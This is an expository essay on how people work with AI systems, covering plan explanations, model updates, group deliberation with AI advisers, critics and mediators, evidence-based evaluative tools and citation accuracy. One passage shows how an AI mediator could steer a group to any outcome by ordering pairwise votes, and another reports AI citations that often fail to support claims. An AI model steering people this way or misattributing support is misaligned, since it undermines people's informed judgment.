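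The robot's map differs from the commander's in six places. Rubble blocks the corridor, the loading-bay door is open, and there are four changes elsewhere in the building. The robot could report all six, but most have nothing to do with this trip. If it reports only the open door, which is on its route, the commander will see that the route is possible but not why the robot isn't taking a shorter one. If it also reports the blocked corridor, she will understand why it chose this route.

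Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, study explanations of this kind. A "model" here is a picture of the situation, including the goals and the available actions. Let M be the person's model, E a set of corrections and π the robot's plan. E is a complete explanation if, once the person has made the corrections, no other plan π′ costs less:

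C(π, M + E) ≤ C(π′, M + E) for every π′

The best explanation is the smallest E that meets this condition. In the example, E contains two corrections. If the robot had already made the trip, one correction might be enough, because the commander would have seen the robot pass through the door.

Brief explanations can cause trouble later. Suppose the robot justifies its next trip by reporting a new hole in a wall. On the commander's map, the hole seems to open a five-minute route to the trapped man, so the first trip looks like a mistake. Rubble blocks that route further on, but the robot has never had to mention it. Partners who work together for a long time need explanations that later ones won't undermine, and these explanations may have to include more information.

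A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the person expects, but this can be inefficient, or impossible if the expected corridor is blocked. On the maps that Chakraborti and colleagues used, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the person's map. Plans that already made sense on that map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

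To see whether people explain plans in this way, the researchers gave 22 participants the robot's role and asked them to mark corrections on a teammate's map. Participants given no limit mostly marked every difference. When asked to give as little information as possible, most gave the smallest complete explanation.

In a second study, 27 people played the commander in a game. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best one, and lost 20 for a wrong judgment and 5 for requesting an explanation. People who requested an explanation were usually right, and they could tell when an explanation showed only that a route was possible. They requested explanations less often when the route already made sense on their own map, but still did about a third of the time.

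These were small studies under favourable conditions. The robot had full access to the person's map, whereas no one has a record of what a doctor believes about her patient. The robot's corrections were also true. If it had mistaken a shadow for rubble, the same explanation would have made a bad route look like the best one. Model reconciliation helps a person understand a plan, but the commander would need evidence such as a photograph of the corridor to check it.

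The method suits cases where one missing fact causes the disagreement. If a kidney test that came back this morning leads the system to advise the doctor against a drug she would normally prescribe, one sentence about the test will settle the disagreement.

### Why a more accurate AI can be a worse partner

People who work with an AI learn over time where it tends to go wrong, but an update can make that knowledge false. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

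With 1,000 patients, the old version of the AI makes 50 mistakes. Suppose these all concern younger patients, and the doctor catches them all by checking every prediction about that group. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, all about elderly patients. If she still checks only the predictions about younger patients, she misses all 20, so more mistakes go uncaught even though the AI has improved.

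Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here that is 930 out of 950, or about 98 per cent. The score counts all new mistakes equally, so it is high even though the update does harm by making mistakes exactly where the doctor has stopped checking. The paper also gives a stricter definition that accounts for where the user trusts the AI, but developers can rarely know this for each user.

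To test the effect of updates, the researchers designed a game in which players label objects as defective or not with the help of an AI called Marvin. A player who accepts Marvin's label earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong. The player can instead have the correct label worked out, which earns nothing. Marvin starts out right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every label earns nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). But its mistakes follow a pattern. It might be wrong about all blue squares and right about everything else, and a player who discovers this can earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

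Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got an updated version of Marvin that was right 85 per cent of the time. When the update only removed mistakes, so that Marvin was wrong only about small blue squares, players earned more. When the update introduced new mistakes, they did worse than players who still had the old version, because they had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

The game also shows that people can work well with an AI without an explanation of its process. The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, and nobody told them how Marvin worked. They did well by learning when Marvin was wrong, without knowing why. The pattern of errors was simple and depended on features they could see, which helped.

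Ordinary retraining can make this kind of knowledge out of date. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were more accurate, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. Adding a penalty for new mistakes during training improved compatibility, with little loss of accuracy up to a point and growing losses after that. Where new mistakes remain, a developer could tell users what has changed. Being told to start checking the elderly patients would help the doctor more than an explanation of any single prediction.

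### Choosing AI teammates and overruling them

Real AI systems are rarely as regular as Marvin. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced quiz players work with 16 AI agents in two tournaments. Before each game, each team picked two agents, which it knew only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and from what it had seen in earlier rounds.

On some questions, an agent could answer for the team on its own, and a wrong answer could cost points, but the players could prevent this by muting it. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence after only the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute the agent for the rest of the game.

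The researchers estimated that muting gained points for eight of the nine teams, and that together the teams gained 79 per cent of what they would have with perfect foresight. But the teams muted at the best moment only 9 per cent of the time and were late in 73 per cent of cases, when an agent might already have lost them points.

On the other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.6 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.4 per cent. An agent picked at random was right 59.2 per cent of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two agents to follow would have scored 77.5 per cent. The players' final answers beat both figures, so this is a case of complementary performance.

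Explanations played a modest part in teams' decisions to change their answers. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted the reasons for the changes. Agreement among the agents accounted for 54.8 per cent of cases, something the players knew for 35 per cent, explanations for 4.4 per cent and an agent's reputation for 2 per cent. Reputation seems to have mattered more when teams chose their agents. At the in-person tournament, the order in which teams picked agents matched the agents' performance fairly well.

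When explanations persuaded people, it was often for poor reasons. Players favoured explanations that quoted text or repeated words from the question, but signs that the agent had understood the question were better guides to whether it was right. Evidence taken from the question's clues was the only feature that ranked high both for persuading players and for indicating a right answer. An agent's agreement could also mislead people. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 60.7 per cent of the time.

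Teams improved over the tournament. When the agents disagreed, the share of cases in which players picked the right one rose from 27.1 to 87.5 per cent. Practice may not explain all of this, because topics changed between rounds. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind those of late 2026. In addition, the question writers had tried to write questions on which people and AI would have different strengths.

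### Work that is too long to read

A quiz team can judge an answer in seconds and soon learns whether it was right. People can also look over short pieces of work before using them. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 2,234 people make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those working with an AI agent made 50 per cent more per worker, and their text was better. But a coding agent may work for hours and change thousands of lines, and a research agent may read hundreds of papers to write one report. The person in charge can't follow every step, and reading everything afterwards would use up much of the time saved.

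The older work on automation suggests what the programmer needs instead. She needs to see the agent's plan before it starts, so that she can correct a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. She needs to know when the agent departs from the plan or tries the same repair for the fifth time, just as a pilot needs to know when there is ice on the wing. She also needs to be able to stop the agent halfway without losing the good part of its work. A log of every action would be nearly useless, even though it would contain all this information, because the few entries that matter would be hard to find.

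How well people supervise such agents over months is a harder question. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024. Most were about how people and agents divide up roles, coordinate and build shared knowledge. Few looked at how teams form or how they improve in the long run.

### An advantage for the black box

Knowing more about how an AI works can also make people worse at using it. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) had 288 people predict house prices with the help of models that differed in complexity and in whether people could see their rules. They distinguish between learning from the AI (picking up its rules and making better predictions alone) and learning about the AI (finding out how much weight its advice deserves).

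Transparent models, especially simple ones, helped people learn from the AI. Black-box models and more complex transparent ones helped people learn about the AI, by making them less likely to dismiss good advice. As a result, people who were poor at the task did best with a moderately complex transparent model, while people who were good at it did best with a black-box model.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Explore How AI Can Strengthen, Not Replace, Human Collaboration*, Jiang explains that skilled people judge an AI's mistakes much more harshly than their own, and even more harshly when they can see its rules. Participants also thought the black-box model, whose rules were hidden, was the most complex.

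According to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, a field experiment at the fashion company Tapestry found that staff who decide how many products to send to each shop were more willing to follow a model they could not interpret than one they could. The underlying paper is DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues' *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. The researchers warn that people who can see how an algorithm works may think they understand it better than they do. They also found that staff accepted recommendations more readily when respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the algorithm.

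These findings are good evidence against the idea that more transparency always improves teamwork. But the black box helped skilled people because they had been giving the AI too little weight. If people are giving an AI too much weight, the same air of sophistication will do harm, and they can't tell from the black box itself which mistake they are making. Someone has to establish beforehand that the AI is good. The Tapestry staff seem to have taken their colleagues' part in the testing as a sign that this had been done.

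### Can a track record replace an explanation?

Marvin's players relied on what they had seen the AI get right and wrong, as did the quiz teams when they chose and muted their agents. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this knowledge of an AI's record with explanations. Its 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, and could revise each prediction after seeing an AI's. Some also saw which facts influenced the AI's predictions, some learned the actual outcome after each couple, and some got both.

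Seeing the outcomes led people to follow the AI more, and more reliably than explanations did, but neither made their predictions much more accurate. When the AI had done worse than a participant's own first guess, the participant trusted it less on later couples and often moved away from its advice. Because the AI was better than people at this task, these reactions made their predictions less accurate. Participants also saw only ten couples, plus two for practice, which is very few for learning an AI's strengths.

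Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that track records and explanations work best together. They re-examined the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review and found that only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with feedback, in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. They then compared each combination of person and AI with whichever did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both, it did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

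This would make sense if people learn from an explanation which features to look at, and learn from feedback whether those features help predict the AI's mistakes. But the comparison is between different studies, none of which varied the feedback. Ahn and colleagues varied both explanations and feedback and found only modest effects on accuracy, so the idea still needs to be tested in a longer experiment.

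A track record also takes time to build. The typical study in Berger and colleagues' analysis had 30 trials. An AI that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of getting 30 cases in a row right (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so a perfect run of that length can't rule out an error rate a little below 10 per cent. If one in twenty of the doctor's patients is of a particular kind, she will need to see about 600 patients to check the system on 30 of that kind. For an agent whose tasks each take a day, 30 results take more than a month.

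So a track record can replace an explanation for deciding which AI to use, and for which work, provided there are many similar cases and the results come back soon. The doctor can't tell from it whether today's patient is an exception, and if she never learns how her patients fared, she has no record to consult. The record also applies to only one version of the system. After an update, she would have to go back to checking the elderly patients, even if the old version did well with them.

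## Can an AI take part in a human group's reasoning?

A doctor who has learned when to trust a diagnostic system may still have to persuade colleagues who have never used it. They can trust her account of its record, or they can ask her for reasons to think the patient has coeliac disease. She and her colleagues also have to agree on one plan to follow, which can be difficult even when everyone wants the same thing.

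### What should we do?

The economist Robert Sugden illustrated this difficulty with two footballers, in an example that *Approaching Collectivity Collectively* retells. One has the ball and must pass it left or right just as his team-mate starts to run. The chance of a goal depends on both choices:

| | Team-mate runs left | Team-mate runs right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass left | 10% | 0% |
| Pass right | 0% | 11% |

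Both players should obviously go right, but standard game theory can't show this. In the theory, each player asks "What should I do?", and the answer depends on what the other player does. Suppose the passer thinks his team-mate will run right with probability p. Passing right then produces a goal with probability 0.11p and passing left with probability 0.10(1 − p), so he should pass right if p is above 10/21, or about 48 per cent. But his team-mate is also trying to work out what the passer will do, so the passer has no basis for choosing a value of p.

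Caring about the team isn't enough to solve the footballers' problem. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* explains Michael Bacharach's distinction between a team benefactor, who wants what is best for the team, and a team reasoner, who also looks at the decision from the team's point of view. Both footballers are already benefactors, since they want the same goal, but they still can't work out what to do.

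Bacharach, Sugden and Natalie Gold developed the theory of team reasoning, in which each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" According to *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, the players look for the outcome that is best for the group and, if there is exactly one, each does their part in it, which here means going right. *Testing team reasoning* notes that there is little experimental evidence on games like this, but that virtually everyone in it chooses the better option.

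People could reach the same result in other ways. If each footballer expects the other to choose as he does, he compares 11 per cent with 10 and goes right without thinking of the team as an agent. Nick Chater, who proposed questioning AI systems much as people question one another, and several colleagues have developed a theory called virtual bargaining, in which people imagine what they would agree to if they had time to talk, and then act as if they had agreed to it.

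None of these theories implies that people need an explanation to coordinate. If a coach shouts "right" and each of two players knows the other heard it, they will both go right without asking why. The shout makes going right a focal point, which is game theorists' term for an option that stands out. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* reports that people are remarkably good at using focal points to coordinate without communicating. An AI that tells two ambulance crews which road each should take could work the same way.

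But the coach could also shout "left". The players would still coordinate, but they would be slightly less likely to score, and if they didn't know which side was better, they would never find out that the advice was poor. A group that wants the best plan, not just a shared one, has to be able to judge the recommendation.

### How one right answer can win

Sometimes only one member of a group has the right answer. Whether the group adopts it depends partly on demonstrability, the degree to which that person can show the others that it is right. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out four conditions:

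- The members agree on a system for working out the answer, such as arithmetic.
- They have enough information to find the answer within that system.
- Those who are wrong know the system well enough to recognize a right answer when someone presents it.
- The person who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

An old puzzle meets all four. A man buys a horse for £60, sells it for £70, buys it back for £80 and sells it again for £90. How much has he made? Three people in a group of four say £10, because they think he lost £10 when he bought the horse back. The fourth says £20 and points out that he paid £140 in total and received £160. The others can check this in seconds, so she wins the argument even if they think she is bad at maths. Laughlin and Ellis found that on mathematical problems, one member with the right answer was generally enough for the group to get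 it right.

Suppose an AI gives the group the answer "£20" without any reasons. One member may work backwards from it, discover the argument about the totals and persuade the rest. The AI has then helped, but the others accept the answer because of that member's argument. If nobody finds an argument, the group can only ignore the AI or defer to it. An AI that can't give reasons the members can follow, or evidence they can check, can therefore persuade the group only by authority. A good track record may justify that authority, but the members would then be discussing the AI's record instead of the problem about the horse.

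Giving reasons doesn't always work. Colleagues who don't know statistics may not understand a statistical argument, and a sound argument of 200 steps may be too long for a half-hour meeting. On Thursday, the old biopsy report would meet the four conditions fairly well, because the other doctors agree on what flattened gut lining suggests and can read the report themselves.

### Why people give one another reasons

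Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory of reasoning helps explain how groups can find answers that their members would miss alone. As Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, human reasoning evolved largely to justify positions to other people and to evaluate the justifications they offer. People thinking alone tend to collect support for what they already believe because they don't hear the objections that someone would usually raise in a discussion.

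An AI's reasons are therefore most useful to a group when someone in it is motivated to look for faults in them. If all four doctors already suspect coeliac disease, an AI's polished argument for it may get no more scrutiny than it would from one doctor working alone.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* suggests that a varied team of AI agents could provide some of this scrutiny. The agents would look for flaws in one another's proposals, and the transcript of their debate would serve as the explanation. The paper proposes varying the agents' instructions, training data and underlying design. It warns that a single model told to criticize itself does not provide an independent check, because the critic shares the gaps in the model's training data.

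A majority vote is much more reliable when the agents' mistakes are independent. If three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so real teams of agents probably fall between these two cases.

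A transcript also differs from the AI debates described earlier, which end when a judge picks a winner. People given a transcript still have to discuss the matter among themselves, and it will help them only if at least one of them can follow the decisive argument and repeat it to a colleague who objects.

### The AI as adviser

An AI can join a group's discussion in several roles. As an adviser, it makes claims about the question the group is discussing, such as whether a patient has coeliac disease. As a mediator, it describes what the members think and where they might agree. As a critic, it looks for weaknesses in the answer the group is moving towards.

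In most experiments with groups, the AI has been an adviser. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, with help from COMPAS, the risk program at issue in the Wisconsin case. People saw only the program's yes-or-no prediction. After some practice cases with feedback, 93 people judged six defendants alone. Another 233 people worked in 92 groups of two or three, which had to reach a unanimous decision by text chat.

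| | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI, COMPAS, more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. COMPAS was right about only 57 per cent of the defendants in the experiment, so following it more closely could hardly have made groups more accurate.

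Combining several people's opinions doesn't seem to explain the increase. If three people each had a 53 per cent chance of accepting a wrong recommendation and then voted independently, a majority would accept it about 54 per cent of the time, rather than 68. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all the wrong recommendations were equally tempting, but the discussion itself probably made a difference.

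In the chat logs, some groups began with the AI's prediction and looked for reasons to support it. Members also cited it as evidence for their own opinions, and some groups used it to break a deadlock. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This is to be expected when demonstrability is low. Nobody could show that a particular defendant would reoffend, and the AI gave no reasons to discuss, so deferring to it was an easy way to finish.

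Groups did have some advantages. When they correctly overruled the AI, they were more confident than individuals who did so. Individuals' accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for Black defendants (48 per cent) than for White defendants, while the gap for groups was under two points. But group members were no better than individuals at understanding which facts influenced the AI's predictions.

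These were strangers on the internet, and experienced teams may use an AI adviser better. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that deciding in teams may have helped an algorithmic tool succeed, although the experiment could not compare teams directly with individuals.

### Explanations that a group can use together

In a different paper, *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied how groups use explanations. Their participants were not taking an AI system's advice but deciding whether a public employment office should adopt one, an Austrian algorithm that estimated job-seekers' chances of finding work. Eight focus groups (31 people in total) and 12 people working alone received printed cards that answered 36 questions about the system's data, calculations, use and purpose. They then answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker,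 such as whether he could appeal.

People working alone got about three of the four questions right on average, compared with about two for people in groups. They often calculated Harald's score exactly, which no group did. But they had five more minutes for the questions than the groups (20 instead of 15), and the samples were small, so this is weak evidence that groups understand explanations less well.

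One group's failure shows how a lack of information can prevent a group from demonstrating a right answer. A member asked for the exact weight of each factor to calculate Harald's score, but the weights were on a more detailed card than the one the group was using, and the others settled for an estimate. In two groups of job-seekers, some members gave up trying to understand the cards. A group of job trainers and counsellors who knew one another got everything right, though they also estimated the score.

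Groups were better at finding things to argue about. One group noticed that the system gave a woman with a degree who worked in IT a 30 per cent chance of finding a job, but gave 52 per cent to a man who had only completed compulsory schooling and worked as a cleaner. The members looked at the card together and later used it when they discussed whether the system was acceptable. They could all see the comparison, whereas if the explanation had been on one person's screen, the others would have had only that person's account of it.

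### The AI as critic

Groups sometimes ask a member to play devil's advocate against the prevailing opinion. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that these objections lack authenticity and that making them can threaten the person's acceptance in the group. An AI doesn't believe its objections either, but it can raise them without risking friendships at work.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested four such critics, all built on GPT-3.5. The 350 participants, in 120 groups, again predicted reoffending with help from an AI adviser. Some critics challenged the adviser's prediction, and others challenged the majority of the group. Some posted three short objections at the start, while others joined the conversation and replied to what people wrote. A fifth set of groups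 had no critic.

Only the critic that challenged the adviser and replied to people made groups significantly more accurate than those without a critic, and the result barely reached significance (p = 0.047). Even if none of the critics worked, there would be nearly a one in five chance that at least one of four independent comparisons would pass the usual 5 per cent test (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). The result is promising but needs repeating.

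The same critic made discussions longer and less pleasant. Groups that used it were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than people without a critic did. A hospital that judged such a tool by whether staff liked it might well reject the most accurate version.

The researchers had also given the adviser a hidden weakness by excluding Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences from its training data. It was right about only 37.5 per cent of such defendants, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. The critic did not reliably help groups on these cases, where they needed help most. It had the adviser's predictions but no information about how the adviser was trained, so it could raise general doubts but couldn't identify the fault.

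A critic therefore needs to raise specific objections that the group's members can look into, though it doesn't need to prove the group wrong. Members can do little with a question like "Is the model biased?", but they have a good reason to set the prediction aside if the critic points out that the training data contained no defendants like this one. Participants in the experiment began to ignore critics that repeated themselves or kept asking about facts that nobody had.

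### The AI as mediator

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. The system drafts several possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and selects one that should have broad support. The members then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

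The experiments had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated the AI's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, and the successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British public.

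These are good results, but a group can agree on a clear, balanced statement that is factually wrong. A mediator's only claim is that the statement represents the members, so that is what it has to justify.

Each member can check, without an explanation, whether the mediator's statement covers their own opinion. Suppose a council is discussing a charge on cars, and one councillor has written that disabled drivers should be exempt. She knows what she meant, so she can see at once whether the statement mentions it. To check that the mediator also treated the others fairly, she would have to read their opinions.

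The finished statement can't show her whether the mediator steered the group towards one acceptable outcome instead of another. For example, three councillors might rank three drafts like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the mediator holds a vote between A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The mediator can produce any of the three results by choosing the order, even though each vote is fair.

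The councillors therefore need to know what rule the mediator uses to combine their rankings, preferably before it starts. This is a process explanation, but it only has to cover a voting rule that fits on a page, not how the neural network writes its drafts. If the system acts on predictions of their rankings, the councillors also need a chance to correct those predictions.

### Preparing people to argue

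An AI can also help before the discussion starts, without saying anything about the answer. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 1,173 Americans, in 391 groups of three, to prepare for a discussion in one of three ways. Some spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, by text chat.

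The researchers scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their positions and how respectfully they treated counter-arguments. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. About 62 per cent of the AI groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed. When members started on the same side, the discussions were about equally good however people had prepared.

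This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory quite well. Reflecting alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. The AI's questions seem to have partly played the role of an opponent. They also led people to change their minds earlier. While talking to the AI, 30 per cent of people changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 per cent of those watching the video. But by the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions.

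The scores measure how people argued, not whether they reached better conclusions. The questions came from the same language model that did the scoring, so the scores may be biased towards arguments in its own style. They agreed well with another model's scores and with human ratings of 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely.

An AI in this role needs to explain very little, because it makes no claim for the group to accept. It could still influence people through its choice of questions, but anyone can read the questions and see whether they favor one side.

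### Who answers for a claim that nobody can defend?

Suppose a group of doctors accepts a diagnosis only because an AI system made it, and it turns out to be wrong. Each doctor can say she went along with the group, which went along with the system. A doctor can lose her licence or her colleagues' respect over a mistake, but the system can't. Nobody can find where the group's reasoning went wrong either, because the doctors never reasoned about the diagnosis themselves.

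In a 2023 experiment, Chiang and colleagues asked participants to divide the credit or blame for each decision after learning the outcome. When the decision was right, people in groups took less credit for themselves and gave more to the AI than individuals did. When it was wrong, they did not blame the AI significantly more than individuals did. That is mildly reassuring, but a mistake cost participants only a 40-cent bonus, and they did not have to explain it to anyone affected by it, such as a patient.

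Someone can still take responsibility for using a claim they can't defend directly. One of the doctors might say she doesn't know why the system chose coeliac disease, but it was right about 28 of the last 30 patients with similar results. She is defending her decision to rely on the system, as doctors do with laboratory tests whose chemistry they don't remember. Her colleagues can question that record, and if the diagnosis is wrong, they can expect her to explain why she thought the record was good enough.

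If nobody is willing to do even that, the group would do better to treat the diagnosis as a suggestion to investigate. A blood test for coeliac antibodies is cheap and would give the doctors evidence that any of them could defend.

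## Which forms of explanation have been proposed, and what does each do?

Few AI outputs come with evidence as easy to defend as a blood test, so researchers have looked for ways to make the outputs themselves easier to assess. Some designs change what a system shows people and when, while others change how developers train the system.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that most AI advice resembles a friend who tells you what to do and then defends it. He prefers a friend who asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. He calls software that works this way evaluative AI. It may narrow down the options, but it doesn't recommend one.

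Suppose the doctor is torn between coeliac disease and a bleeding ulcer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an evaluative tool on a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding x, it is

log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The top line is how common the finding is among people with the illness, and the bottom line is how common it is among people with the alternatives. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 means that the finding is twice as common in the illness, so it doubles the odds. The percentages here are invented:

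| Finding | Coeliac patients who have it | Ulcer patients who have it | Weight for coeliac disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron tablets have not helped | 60% | 30% | +1 |
| Sister with thyroid disease | 20% | 10% | +1 |
| No stomach pain | 60% | 30% | +1 |
| Takes painkillers every day | 10% | 40% | −2 |

The tool would show her three findings for coeliac disease and one against it. Because there are only two hypotheses, the same findings count three against an ulcer and one for it. The weights add up to +1, so the findings double the odds of coeliac disease. If the two illnesses were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now two to one. But if ulcers are three times as common as coeliac disease among patients like this one, the odds rise only from 1:3 to 2:3, and an ulcer is still more likely.

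Adding the weights also assumes that the findings are independent of one another within each illness. Painkillers can mask the pain of an ulcer, so the absence of pain means little in a man who takes them daily. Le and colleagues' formula includes a factor that shrinks the weight of any finding the user thinks unimportant. If the doctor sets it to zero for stomach pain, the total falls to zero, and the findings give her no reason to change her initial view. A system that only recommended coeliac disease could have made the same mistake, and she would have had less chance of noticing it.

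To test the idea, Le and colleagues asked 302 people to predict whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of the twelve houses.

| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave another answer when the AI was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's answer and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, without the answer | 54% | 41% |
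| Evidence about all three answers | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence about every answer also gave more accurate probabilities, and they took no longer. However, testing with an AI that is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people follow it less. Compared with a recommendation, the full evidence prevented about 21 in every 100 wrong acceptances, but also about 7 in every 100 right ones. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, showing the full evidence would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 76 per cent of the time, even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one.

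Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price.

A newer experiment is less encouraging. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) gave 402 people a similar task, with an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants made their own prediction before seeing any help. When it differed from the AI's, 41 per cent of those who saw a recommendation switched to the AI's answer, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw evidence for and against each price but no recommendation. The rates may have been similar because people could tell from the evidence which answer the AI favoured.

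Miller himself raises the main objection, that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Weighing several options is also more work than accepting one. He therefore recommends the approach for important decisions that people have time to think about, such as a difficult diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. If that holds more widely, the most useful part of an evaluative tool may be the evidence against what the doctor already believes.

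### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing changes when people get the AI's advice but not the advice itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In one, people made a decision before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise it. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

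According to Miller, people accepted somewhat fewer wrong recommendations under cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations, but their overall performance did not improve significantly. They also liked these designs least, which the researchers attributed to reluctance to make the mental effort. This is a practical problem, since a hospital whose staff dislike the delay will probably turn it off.

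A later version shows people the explanation but not the recommendation. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, it reduced overreliance as much as the full evidence did, but people missed the AI's right answer 41 per cent of the time. They often couldn't tell which price the evidence was about, so they ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses.

Experts may not need cognitive forcing. Le and colleagues mention two studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. It also adds no information. A thirty-second wait gives the doctor time to think about her patient, but if she can't tell an ulcer from coeliac disease with the facts she has, the wait won't help.

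### Answers that cite their sources

A link to a source adds information and can make checking much quicker, as with the encyclopedia sentence about Einstein's birthplace. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the questions of whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose.

AI systems now rarely invent the sources they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that only 1 to 2 per cent of the cited web addresses were invented. But the citation right after a claim supported it in only 30 to 46 per cent of cases. Many other claims had support elsewhere, either in another citation or in a page that the system had found but not cited. For at least 15 to 20 per cent of claims, the researchers found no support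 in any of these pages, and those claims were less accurate than the rest.

In medicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three open-weight models made to real publications. About 37 per cent fully supported the claim, 47 per cent supported part of it, and 16 per cent pointed to the wrong paper.

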